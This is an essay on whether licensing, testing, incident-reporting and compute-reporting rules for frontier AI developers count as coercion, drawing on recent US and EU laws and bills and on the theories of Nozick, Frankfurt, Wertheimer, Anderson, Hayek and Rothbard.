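# Is Regulating Frontier AI Developers Coercion? Liberty-Based Objections to Licensing and Compute Reporting

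## The rules in dispute and the shape of the argument

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Training such a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialized chips, called training compute, and legislators often use that number to decide which companies a rule covers. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have enacted or proposed rules requiring these companies to disclose how they guard against disasters, report accidents, have their models tested, withhold a model when officials order it, or get permission before building or releasing one.

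Supporters compare rules for frontier AI developers with those that govern aircraft and medicines. Critics who start from individual liberty answer that the rules are coercive because officials use the threat of a fine to make a company that has harmed nobody do as they say. How far that is true, and how much it matters, depends partly on what each rule requires, which ranges from posting a document on a website to waiting for a government's consent.

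### What the rules demand

The mildest duty is to publish a safety policy. California was the first American state to impose it, in SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026 (New York Law Journal, 2025). Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The statute defines that risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

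SB 53 lets each company decide most of what its framework says, and the state then enforces what the company wrote. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), violations that can bring a civil penalty include failing to follow one's own framework, publish a required document, or report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

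Reporting duties also specify who must receive the information and by when. New York's RAISE Act, which was finalized in March 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, copies much of the California text but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model if it results in injury. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), large developers must also file a statement that lists their business addresses and, if they are privately held, everyone who owns 5 percent or more. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Compute reporting, a duty to tell a public authority about large training runs or computing clusters, belongs at this level too.

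On July 6, 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which goes a step further by requiring large developers to retain an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The fines match New York's. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

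Mandatory testing examines the model itself, whereas an audit of this kind examines whether the company keeps its word. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires such testing for general-purpose models that pose what it calls "systemic risk". The Act presumes that models above a compute threshold pose this risk. Their providers must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model (including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. From August 2026, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to withdraw a model from the market.

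European providers run or commission the tests themselves. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that the government run them. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their bill would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to a Department of Energy program before putting them on the market, and a company that refused the test would lose the right to sell.

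A release restriction is an order or rule that delays, limits or reverses the release of a particular model. Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026 would authorize such orders. One is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination, would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Willfully disobeying an order would be a crime, and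 any violation could cost the developer up to $10 million per day, or up to $450 million if it lasted the full term of a provisional order.

The FRONTIER Act would also impose publication, audit and incident-reporting duties like those in state laws, and would bar states from adding their own on the same subjects. Its licensing requirement would apply to inspectors rather than developers. The very largest developers would have to retain a verification organization that holds a federal license.

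The other bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require covered developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The penalty for defying an emergency shutdown order would be up to $20 million a day, according to the news site Tom's Hardware (*Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*).

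Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both lapse if the current Congress ends in January 2027 without passing them. The legislative tracker LegiScan shows that the House referred the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) to two committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

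A company that needs a license must wait for an official's approval, whereas a company facing a possible release restriction may go ahead until an official stops it. Licensing would also typically shift the burden of proof to the company, which would have to show that its model is safe. At a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to show that a model is dangerous.

Blumenthal and Hawley called for licensing advanced models in a 2023 bipartisan framework that never became law. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes how such a system might work. In Smith's illustration, Microsoft would need a license for the data centers in which OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model and another to release it. The release license could depend on evidence that the model behaves safely. The argument for a training license is that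 harm can occur before release, for example if a rival state steals the model from a badly secured cluster. Smith does not specify penalties. No American statute currently requires a license to train or release a model, but during 2026 the nominally voluntary federal review under Executive Order 14409 came to work much like a release license.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, moved toward the demanding end of this range during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that qualified third parties should test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Anthropic's summary, which has the same title, adds civil penalties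 that would be tied to global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations.

In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a general pause but set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the central passages. The power to block would now cover training and internal use as well as commercial releases. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. That would restrict what a company does with its own model on its own premises, even if it never sells access. Amodei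 also wants federal law to serve mainly as a floor that states may exceed, and wants existing liability for harm left intact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reproduces and endorses the passages on both points.

The technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, calls the result "something close to a license to train". That fairly describes how far the power extends, but Amodei does not ask that every training run wait for approval. A company that heard nothing from the agency could presumably begin.

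### The objection, premise by premise

The charge of coercion can be laid out as an argument with four premises:

1. These rules work by threatening penalties.
2. Threatening someone with a penalty to make them act or refrain is coercion.
3. Coercion needs a special justification, which leaving people alone does not.
4. For rules on frontier developers, that justification is missing.

If all four premises are true, the rules are unjustified. Defenders of the rules therefore have to reject at least one, and the main replies differ in which one they reject.

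The third premise draws on the idea of negative liberty, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous in a 1958 lecture. In this sense, people are free to the extent that others do not interfere with what they could otherwise do, regardless of their means or how wisely they use their freedom. A law that fines people for an action therefore takes away some of their liberty even if the law is good, and whoever passes it must justify it.

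The first premise is almost undeniable, with small exceptions. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to match the industry's best practices in their disclosures. It also calls for a short report on each new model from smaller frontier developers, but the fine that Morrison Foerster describes applies only to large ones. The law restricts the big companies even though, as a defender might point out and the California Legislature found, they were already publishing safety frameworks. Before SB 53 they could stop publishing, and now they cannot stop without risking a penalty. On the negative view of liberty, that is a loss even for a company that never wanted to stop.

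The second premise is more open to dispute. A law against drunk driving threatens drivers with a penalty, but many people would hesitate to say that it coerces sober drivers, or even that it wrongs drunk ones. Some philosophers hold that a threat is coercive only if it violates, or threatens to violate, someone's rights. If they are right, a fine for releasing an untested model is coercive only if the company had a right to release it, and the two sides disagree about whether it did. Consent also complicates the premise. Whatever the company's motives, Amodei has asked for rules that would bind Anthropic, and it sounds odd to call a rule coercive toward someone who requested it. But his request can excuse the rule only as applied to Anthropic, because he cannot consent for a competitor.

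The rival claim, which comes from the early twentieth-century American lawyer and economist Robert Hale, is that regulation reallocates coercion already present in the industry. It accepts the first two premises but disputes the third. A frontier developer controls its chips, trade secrets and the numerical weights of its model because courts and police will act against anyone who takes them. An engineer who copied the weights and posted them online would face threats from the state at least as serious as anything in SB 53. If such threats are coercion, an unregulated AI industry is already full of it, and a new rule changes who may threaten whom. It is hard to see why the new rule should need a special justification when the existing ones do not.

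Hale's reply does not show that any particular rule is worth having, and a critic can still restate the third premise as a matter of degree, so that heavier interference needs a stronger reason. An order forbidding a company to train its next model would then need a much stronger reason than a $1 million fine for failing to publish a document. American free-speech law offers critics a stricter version, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that forbid expression in advance, and some software releases may count as expression.

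Most politicians who favor the rules skip these questions and go straight to the fourth premise. They justify the rules by the danger to other people, which legislators tried to specify in the statutory definitions of catastrophic risk. Amodei's change of position shows how much this justification depends on evidence. By his account, it was still unclear in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, and early legislation might have imposed pointless requirements while missing the real dangers. By June 2026, Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and Amodei concluded that disclosure was no longer enough.

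A critic can accept all of that and still defend the fourth premise, because even if the danger is real, officials may not recognize it in the right models. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need. Lifland, who supports a power to block training and releases, thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, and prefers them to letting companies weigh risks and benefits for the public. A critic can also dispute what officials or their licensed verifiers should be judging. The U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a cost-benefit standard, under which a developer has done enough when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Someone who believes that a company has a right to build what it likes until it harms somebody will object that this standard gives that right no weight.

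## What makes an act coercive, and whether a license requirement qualifies

The objection's second premise is that threatening someone with a penalty to make them act or refrain from acting is coercion. Most earlier political thinkers would have found this obvious. Thomas Aquinas, Thomas Hobbes and Immanuel Kant all associated coercion with the state's power to enforce the law, and thought a state needs that power. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, philosophers paid little sustained attention to what the word means until about 1970. The definitions they have proposed since then disagree about ordinary cases such as a threatened fine.

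Suppose a frontier developer has finished training a model and wants to release it, but the law requires a license that the company does not have. The agency in charge tells the company by letter that it will fine the company for releasing the model without a license, and the company holds the model back. Accounts of coercion disagree about whether the agency coerced the company.

### Nozick's conditions

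The American philosopher Robert Nozick set the terms of the modern debate in a 1969 essay called "Coercion". He imagined two parties, P and Q, and tried to list everything that must be true for P to coerce Q into not doing some action A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy simplifies his list to six conditions:

1. P aims to keep Q from choosing to do A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, P will respond to A with a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
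4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q refrains partly in order to make that consequence less likely.

Nozick reached his conditions for coercion by testing an earlier definition against odd examples. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, goes through them in order. Suppose Q understands P's threat but complies only out of kindness, because he can see that P is upset. P has not coerced him, so the definition must include Q's reason for complying. Or suppose P says that he will turn off his hearing aid if Q utters another word. Q falls silent because talking would now be pointless, but he would have been no worse off if he had carried on. Nozick added a further condition to exclude this case.

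The agency's letter easily meets the first four conditions. The last two depend on the company. If it releases the model anyway and pays, the agency has tried to coerce it and failed. If it holds the model back only because the model keeps failing the company's own safety tests, the agency has not coerced it either. On Nozick's account, a licensing law therefore coerces some of the companies it covers and not others, and an outsider who does not know their reasons cannot tell which. Most theorists agree with him that coercion has to succeed, according to Kiener's entry *Coercion* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A minority, including the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, think of coercion as a technique that people can use without succeeding. Lamond's usage is more useful for judging a statute before anyone has had a chance to obey it.

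Nozick also distinguished threats from warnings. Suppose an employer tells his workers that he will close the factory if they vote for a union. He is warning them if he would close it only because a unionized factory would be unprofitable, but threatening them if he would close it partly to discourage the vote. An insurer that tells a developer its premiums will rise after a risky release is usually giving a warning, because it would raise them even if it had no wish to discourage the release. Legislators set fines largely to deter the forbidden act, so the agency's letter is a threat.

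### Threats, offers and the choice of baseline

A robber who demands a wallet and a baker who demands payment for a loaf both attach an unwelcome consequence to refusal. Nozick distinguished the robber's threat from the baker's offer by comparing each proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". He compared the outcome the recipient likes less. The robber's victim would keep the wallet and get hurt, which is worse than what normally happens to people who keep their wallets. The baker's customer would keep the money and go without bread, which is what normally happens to people who do not buy any.

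Releasing the model and paying the fine is the outcome the developer likes less. Companies normally release software without paying a fine, so the letter looks like a threat.

But "expected" can refer to what people predict or to what morality requires. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats his slave every day, and one morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what the slave can predict, but a threat if the baseline is how anyone ought to treat him. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the one without beatings, so the owner is threatening him.

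Applied to the developer, this rule has the strange result that a just fine could stop being a threat because people got used to it. Suppose the licensing law is twenty years old and the agency has always fined violators, so everyone now predicts a fine for an unlicensed release. If the company has a moral right to release its model without permission, the moral baseline contains no fine. The company prefers that baseline, so the letter is a threat. If the company has no such right and the state ought to fine it, both baselines contain the fine, and the letter is only notice of a fine it would have faced anyway. But when the law was new and nobody yet expected fines, the same letter would have been a threat in either case.

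Another American philosopher, Harry Frankfurt, objected to the predicted baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected to be, yet he is only making them a poorer offer. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a handout from the same course, describes his alternative, which is to ask how the recipient would have fared without the proposer's intervention. Without the merchant, the customers would have no goods at all, so even a high price is an offer. The developer would release its model and pay nothing if the agency did not intervene, so the letter is a threat, however old the law is. The answer depends on how much one removes from the comparison. If one removes the whole state, the company also loses the courts that protect its chips and trade secrets, and Robert Hale's reply to the objection starts from this point.

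Frankfurt thought that a threat can work without being coercive. His essay on coercion, reprinted in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1988), is about the kind that relieves people of moral responsibility for what they do. Someone who hands over a wallet under threat because it is sensible to do so has still made a choice. To be coerced in Frankfurt's sense, the victim must want to avoid the penalty so strongly that he will act on that desire whether or not he thinks he should. The handout's example is a person with a pathological terror of bees who would do anything to avoid a sting.

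A board that compares a fine with expected sales and decides to wait is not in that state. Frankfurt would also deny that a threat coerces someone who can easily escape it, such as a robbery victim whose magic boots can carry him away instantly. A developer that could release the same model from another country at no cost would be in a similar position. Few philosophers accept his test as a general definition of coercion, but it fits cases where "I was coerced" is offered as an excuse. If the company faked its test results to get a license sooner, nobody would accept fear of a fine as an excuse.

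### Wertheimer's two tests

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book, also called *Coercion*, became the standard work on the subject. He built his theory from American court decisions on matters such as contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent to searches. In his account, a proposal is coercive only if it meets two tests. The proposer must threaten to make the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, usually by violating a right, and the recipient must have no reasonable choice but to give in.

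An example from Kiener shows what the rights test adds. A boss who tells an employee "Sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercing her, but one who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" is not, even though she would lose the same job and might need it just as badly.

On Wertheimer's theory, a fine for releasing a model without a license is coercive if the company has a right to release any model that has not yet harmed anyone. If releasing an untested model imposes a risk on strangers that the company has no right to impose, the fine is not coercive, however large it is. Deciding which of these is true requires a separate theory of what companies may do to other people without asking them.

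Whether the company has a reasonable choice depends partly on the size of the penalty, because its main alternative to complying is to release the model and pay the fine. The fines in California's SB 53 would leave a large developer that option, but the daily fines in the FRONTIER Act might not. A quick and cheap licensing process would make complying less burdensome, but it would not count as an alternative, since getting a license is what the agency demands.

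Wertheimer also denied that a single set of facts settles every claim about coercion. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a third handout in the series, gives the example of pressure that is enough to invalidate a confession but may not be enough to excuse a wrongful act. Similarly, a developer might persuade a court that its promise is not binding because officials extracted it improperly, but it would have a much harder time arguing that the same pressure excused its release of a dangerous model.

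### Anderson and the power to enforce

The philosopher Scott Anderson thinks that most of the literature on coercion focuses too much on the victim. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, he points out that Nozick requires very little of the coercer. A bookseller who insists on a high price could meet Nozick's requirements, and so could a child who sincerely demands someone's wallet at the point of a water pistol, even though the child lacks the power that a gunman has.

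Power also explains why threats work even though carrying one out after the victim has refused usually leaves the threatener worse off. A victim who knew this could refuse, and a rational coercer would not bother to make the threat. Anderson argues that people give in because the coercer can do them great damage while losing little himself, and they can't risk finding out whether he is strictly rational. Coercers with a reputation to keep have a further reason to follow through. A licensing agency is one of them, because other developers will take its next warning less seriously if it lets the first unlicensed release go unpunished.

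*The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) holds that to coerce is to use an ability to enforce one's decisions about what someone else will do, typically through force, violence or the threat of them. On this account, direct force counts as well as threats, and we can judge whether an act is coercive without working out which companies complied or what they were thinking.

On this account, whether the letter is coercive depends on what happens when a company ignores it. The agency imposes the fine, a court orders payment, and officers take the money from the company's accounts. Anyone who physically obstructs them risks arrest. The letter is therefore coercive, even toward a developer that never planned to release anything. It would not be coercive if it came from an advisory body that had no way to collect the fine. A cloud provider's threat to stop renting chips to the company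 would also be hard to classify as coercive, although losing the chips might cost the company far more than the fine.

### Hayek's exemption for general rules

The economist Friedrich Hayek writes in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that coercion occurs when "one man's actions are made to serve another man's will". The coercer arranges the alternatives so that what he wants becomes the victim's least painful option. Hayek's examples of "true coercion" include extortion of protection money by gangsters, blackmail, and the state's threats to punish people who disobey its commands. He does not count ordinary economic pressure, such as a monopolist's high prices, as coercion unless the monopolist controls something people cannot live without, like the only spring in an oasis.

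That would seem to condemn the agency, but a few pages later Hayek takes most of it back. He argues that a rule resembles a law of nature if it is known in advance, applies equally to everyone in similar circumstances, and covers situations a person can avoid. A person can plan around such a rule and "need never be coerced". Taxes and military service are harder to avoid, but Hayek thought that being predictable removed most of what is bad about them too.

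Later in the book, Hayek thought that officials who decide who may enter a trade will normally have to discriminate between people arbitrarily, which the rule of law forbids. He allowed an exception when everyone with certain qualifications that can be checked has a right to the license and can enforce that right in an independent court. Officials could not refuse such a license on grounds such as "local need". He considered this kind of license desirable for selling poisons and firearms, for example.

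By this standard, a law requiring the agency to license any model that passed a published set of tests would be acceptable in principle, but a law that let officials refuse a license whenever they thought a model's risks exceeded its benefits would be much harder to defend, because a court would have little to check their decision against.

The exemption is also harder to apply to frontier AI. Hayek was thinking of rules that apply to whole trades, such as building codes. A compute threshold is worded just as generally, but it may cover only a handful of companies, and legislators could have named them when they chose the threshold. A company whose entire business is training frontier models can avoid the rule only by giving up that business.

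The historian Ronald Hamowy criticized Hayek's definition in a review, *Hayek's Concept of Freedom*. In his reply, *Freedom and Coercion* (reprinted in 1981), Hayek conceded that a general rule can be highly oppressive, for example when it enforces religious observance. He therefore wanted rules to be both general and justified by the general purpose of preventing worse coercion, violence or fraud. A licensing law meant to keep biological weapons from terrorists could meet that second condition, but one meant to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI could not.

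### The verdicts side by side

| Account | What one has to find out | Verdict on the threatened fine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick (1969) | Is the fine worse than the normal course of events, and did the company hold back to avoid it? | Usually coercive if the fine is why the company held back |
| Frankfurt | Would the company be better off if the agency had not intervened, and was its fear of the fine irresistible? | A threat, but almost never coercion |
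| Wertheimer | Did the company have a right to release the model without a license, and was giving in its only reasonable choice? | Coercive only if the answer to both is yes |
| Anderson | Can the agency enforce its decision, by force if necessary? | Coercive |
| Hayek | Is the rule general, known in advance and avoidable, and can qualified applicants claim a license in court? | Largely exempt if so; coercive if officials decide at their discretion |

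Only Anderson's and Frankfurt's accounts give nearly unconditional answers, and those answers are opposite. They conflict less than they seem to, because Frankfurt wanted to know when people are not responsible for what they did, while Anderson wanted to know what is distinctive about the power of states and gunmen. A critic of licensing is talking about state power, so Anderson's sense of "coercion" is closer to what the critic means.

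### A permit in return for contracts

Now suppose the agency drops the fine and instead sends a letter offering the company an early bid on government contracts worth $200 million if it gets a permit before releasing the model. If the company releases the model without a permit, it faces no penalty but does not get the early bid.

For a startup that has never sold anything to the government and has no claim to government business, this is an offer on any of the baselines, because refusing would leave the startup's position unchanged.

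A company that has supplied the government for years may see a new permit requirement as a threat. It predicted that the contracts would continue, so measured against that baseline, the government is threatening to take something away. Nozick said much the same about a drug dealer who has always sold to an addict for money and suddenly demands that the addict beat someone up instead. *Coercion: Nozick* questions this and compares the dealer to a shop that raises the price of bread. Frankfurt's subtraction baseline supports treating the government like the shop, because without the government as a customer the company would have no government contracts, and the new terms are therefore only a worse offer. Frankfurt made an exception for recipients in the proposer's power, meaning that they badly need the benefit, cannot readily get it elsewhere, and face unfair terms for it. The addict meets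 all three conditions, but a developer with plenty of private customers does not.

Even the startup's offer can be a threat under the moral baseline. If every qualified bidder is entitled to equal treatment, a firm without a permit loses something it had a right to, even if it has never won a contract. Wertheimer discussed a similar case in which a passerby offers to save a drowning man for $10,000. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is drowning, but a threat if the passerby has a duty to rescue him for nothing. Wertheimer added a third possible baseline, how the recipient experiences the proposal, and did not think any one of the three was always correct.

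Whether an offer is coercive also depends on what else the government is doing. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagined an employer who hires a destitute person on an island for a pittance. If the employer has also been preventing anyone from building a boat, Zimmerman considers the job offer coercive, because the worker would have had something better without the interference. Officials would be doing something similar if they warned private customers away from unpermitted models and then offered government contracts to permit holders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that in such cases blocking the alternatives is the coercive act, and the offer merely takes advantage of it. The federal review of 2026 made this a practical question in the United States.

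If the agency combined its two letters, offering contracts to companies with a permit and threatening to fine those that release a model without one, philosophers would call the combined threat and offer a "throffer". It would still count as a threat despite the contracts, because being fined would leave a company worse off than normal.

### Why the label does not settle whether a rule is wrong

A police officer who comes across an armed robbery and shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" is making a threat much like the robber's. Anderson concludes that the officer is coercing the robber and is right to do so, after considering two other descriptions. The first is that the threat is coercive because it is at least presumptively wrong, but people do not usually think that about threats in defense of an innocent victim. The second is that the threat is not coercion at all. It would then be hard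 to explain why the state may stop a well-meaning private group from enforcing its own good causes at gunpoint, since the state objects to the group's method.

By that reasoning, parking fines, tax collection and laws against theft are coercive too, along with most of the rules that developers now face. Under Nozick's 1969 conditions, someone who obeys a law to avoid its penalty has usually been coerced, and Hayek thought the only way to prevent people from coercing one another was to threaten them with coercion. A licensing law is coercive in this broad sense, but that is a very weak objection to it.

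A moralized account of coercion, such as Wertheimer's, builds rights into the definition, which makes the charge of coercion more serious but harder to establish. Nozick had moved in this direction by 1974, when he wrote that whether a person acts voluntarily after others have limited his options "depends upon whether these others had the right to act as they did", a passage that Anderson quotes in *Coercive Wage Offers*. On such a view, a critic cannot use the claim that a licensing law is coercive to show that it is wrong. The critic would first have to show that the law violates the company's rights, which would already settle the argument.

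The four-premise objection is tempting partly because it is easy to confuse these two senses of coercion. The second premise, that a threatened penalty is coercion, is plainly true in the broad sense, while the third, that coercion needs a special justification, is plainly true in the moralized sense. The argument works only if both premises are true in the same sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a middle view, probably the most common, that might support the objection to licensing. It holds that coercion always involves something that would be wrong without a good enough reason. Some philosophers add that being subject to another person's will is bad for someone even when it does not wrong them. But a defender of licensing can reply that threats of force are merely powerful and easy to abuse, so officials' use of them should be watched closely but not presumed wrong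 in each case. To justify that presumption, the critic has to say what the company was entitled to do before the agency wrote to it, and libertarians usually do this with a theory of property.

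## The libertarian case against licensing AI development

Libertarians oppose requiring a license to train or release a model for three independent reasons: the requirement violates property rights, its supporters have not met their burden of proof, and officials do not know enough to run it. Most of the think-tank writers who oppose AI licensing rely on the last two, but the property argument is the most radical and would rule out the most regulation.

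### The company's own machines

Murray Rothbard, an American economist and one of the strictest libertarian theorists, held that people own their bodies, can acquire unowned things, and may not start using force against others or their property. A company about to train a model seems to respect these principles. It bought its chips or rents them from a willing owner, and its engineers chose to work there. If it also holds its training data lawfully, which authors and publishers have disputed in court, then an official who forbids it to train the model without a license is threatening people who have used no force against anyone.

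Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly, and that a state may only enforce contracts and protect people against force, theft and fraud. Licensing peaceful production goes beyond those functions, although Nozick found peaceful but risky acts harder to deal with.

Rothbard would also reject a license with published tests and a right of appeal to the courts, which Hayek could accept. In *F.A. Hayek and the Concept of Coercion*, published by Mises Daily, he points out that a rule enslaving everybody every third year would be general and known in advance. He compares a society full of such rules with one where everyone is free, except that once a year the monarch commits one arbitrary act of aggression against one person. He plainly thinks the second society is freer. Clear criteria would make a license easier to plan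 around, but he would still consider it an invasion of property.

Rothbard defines coercion as the invasive use or threat of violence against someone's person or "just" property. Like Wertheimer's, this definition depends on a prior account of rights, so calling a license coercive adds nothing to the case against it. Libertarians have noticed this dependence themselves. Hans-Hermann Hoppe, introducing Rothbard's work in Mises Daily, says that aggression cannot be defined without a prior theory of property. In Zwolinski's (2024) example from *Libertarianism, Oversimplified*, taking a television from your living room is aggression if you own it, but restitution if you stole it from me.

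A believer in natural rights can accept this and drop the word "coercion." On this view, people have property rights before any legislature grants them, and those rights determine who is using force first. An agency that shuts down a developer's data center is therefore attacking the developer's property, unlike police who defend that property by stopping a thief from stealing chips.

That reply is consistent, but it depends entirely on the theory of property. Zwolinski, a philosopher and co-author of a history of libertarian thought, finds Rothbard's argument for that theory weak. Rothbard says we must choose between people fully owning themselves, one class owning everyone else, and everybody owning an equal share of everybody else. He finds the last two unacceptable, so he concludes that people fully own themselves. Zwolinski answers that there are countless other possibilities, because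 ownership is a bundle of separate rights that can be combined in different ways. Owning land, for example, does not settle whether you may dam a river that flows on to your neighbor's farm.

Similarly, owning a cluster of chips surely includes the right to keep other people off it. But the meaning of "own" doesn't settle whether the owner may run any computation, including one that produces a system able to help a stranger make a pathogen. Walter Block has defended Rothbard against these criticisms, and Zwolinski has replied.

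Rothbard's premises lead to conclusions that most opponents of licensing don't want to accept. He concluded from them that taxation is aggression and that no state can be justified, so anyone who rejects an AI license on his grounds has to also reject the taxes that pay for the police.

A company has no body to own, so it is also unclear how it can claim a liberty that rests on self-ownership. A libertarian can answer that a company is a group of people who have pooled their property, and that they do not lose their rights by cooperating. But a corporation's shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but usually cannot be sued for more. Strangers injured by a model never agreed to that limit, as lenders do when they lend. The shareholders are therefore claiming an individual's freedom to act without taking full responsibility for the results.

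The question of who holds the right also arises in the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the law that comes closest to adopting the property argument. The act declares that the state constitution's protections for property and expression include a fundamental right to own and use computational resources. Its operative clause refers to "citizens' fundamental rights", whereas the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* describes the act as a guarantee for "individuals and organizations". Either way, the act binds only state and local government, so it could not block a federal license. New Hampshire considered a similar bill in 2026, but it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124* (2026).

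### Who has to prove what

Someone who finds Rothbard too absolute can still hold that liberty is the default and that whoever wants to restrict it must justify doing so. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, bases this presumption on the fact that no government has everyone's consent. A majority that acts through government forces the minority to go along, so it should have to show why government needs to act.

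Montana's act turns the presumption into a legal test. A restriction on lawful computing, including a permit requirement, must be "demonstrably necessary" and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. In *Freedom First*, Friedman (2026) proposes almost the same test for AI regulation in general and adds that a restriction must be unlikely to create the concentrations of power it is meant to prevent. He would rely on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and defamation, and rejects any system that requires developers to get approval before releasing their work to the public.

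A license seems to reverse this presumption. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress in 2023 for an agency to license large AI projects, Law & Liberty's *AI's Future* replied that this would apply the precautionary principle. Under that principle, the government acts against a possible serious harm even when the evidence is speculative, and innovators have to show that their work is safe. The essay objects that the principle gives too little weight to the harm of going without an invention. It credits AI with speeding up Covid vaccines, for example.

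The essay also argues that officials would be too cautious. An official gets blamed for licensing a product that causes trouble but hears little about rejecting a harmless and very useful one, because people do not miss a product they have never seen.

These are good reasons to worry about how a licensing agency would behave, but the complaint about the reversed burden of proof confuses two burdens. Legislators have to justify requiring driving licenses. Once they have, it is fair to make each learner prove he can drive. The presumption of liberty applies to the legislators' decision, so it does not rule out licensing, but it does require supporters to explain why a milder measure, such as the FRONTIER Act's hearings, would not work. Their best answer is probably that some harms could happen during training, before officials know there is a reason to hold a hearing.

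The mildest alternative is for AI companies to slow down voluntarily, as the title of Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) suggests. Developers usually answer that a company that slows down alone will fall behind its rivals.

The presumption also limits officials' grounds for refusing a license. According to Reason (2025), the testing program in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would collect data on loss of control and threats to infrastructure, but also on the erosion of "economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Evidence that a model could help someone attack a power grid would not justify restricting it to protect jobs. *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (Reason, 2026) objects that Amodei's latest proposal would let the government block models that pose an "unacceptable risk" but doesn't define the term. Amodei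 does ask for a well-defined administrative process, but officials would still need a standard to apply in it.

### What officials cannot know

Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that no planning office could gather it all. This is his best-known argument against central planning, and it does not depend on his definition of coercion. He later described competition as a way of discovering things nobody would otherwise know.

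Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long defended a similar idea under the name "permissionless innovation". R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes it as letting people experiment with a technology unless it poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. Thierer's main example is the internet, where entrepreneurs could try things, fail and try again without asking permission. He points out that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies. An official deciding which companies to license would have had little reason to choose them.

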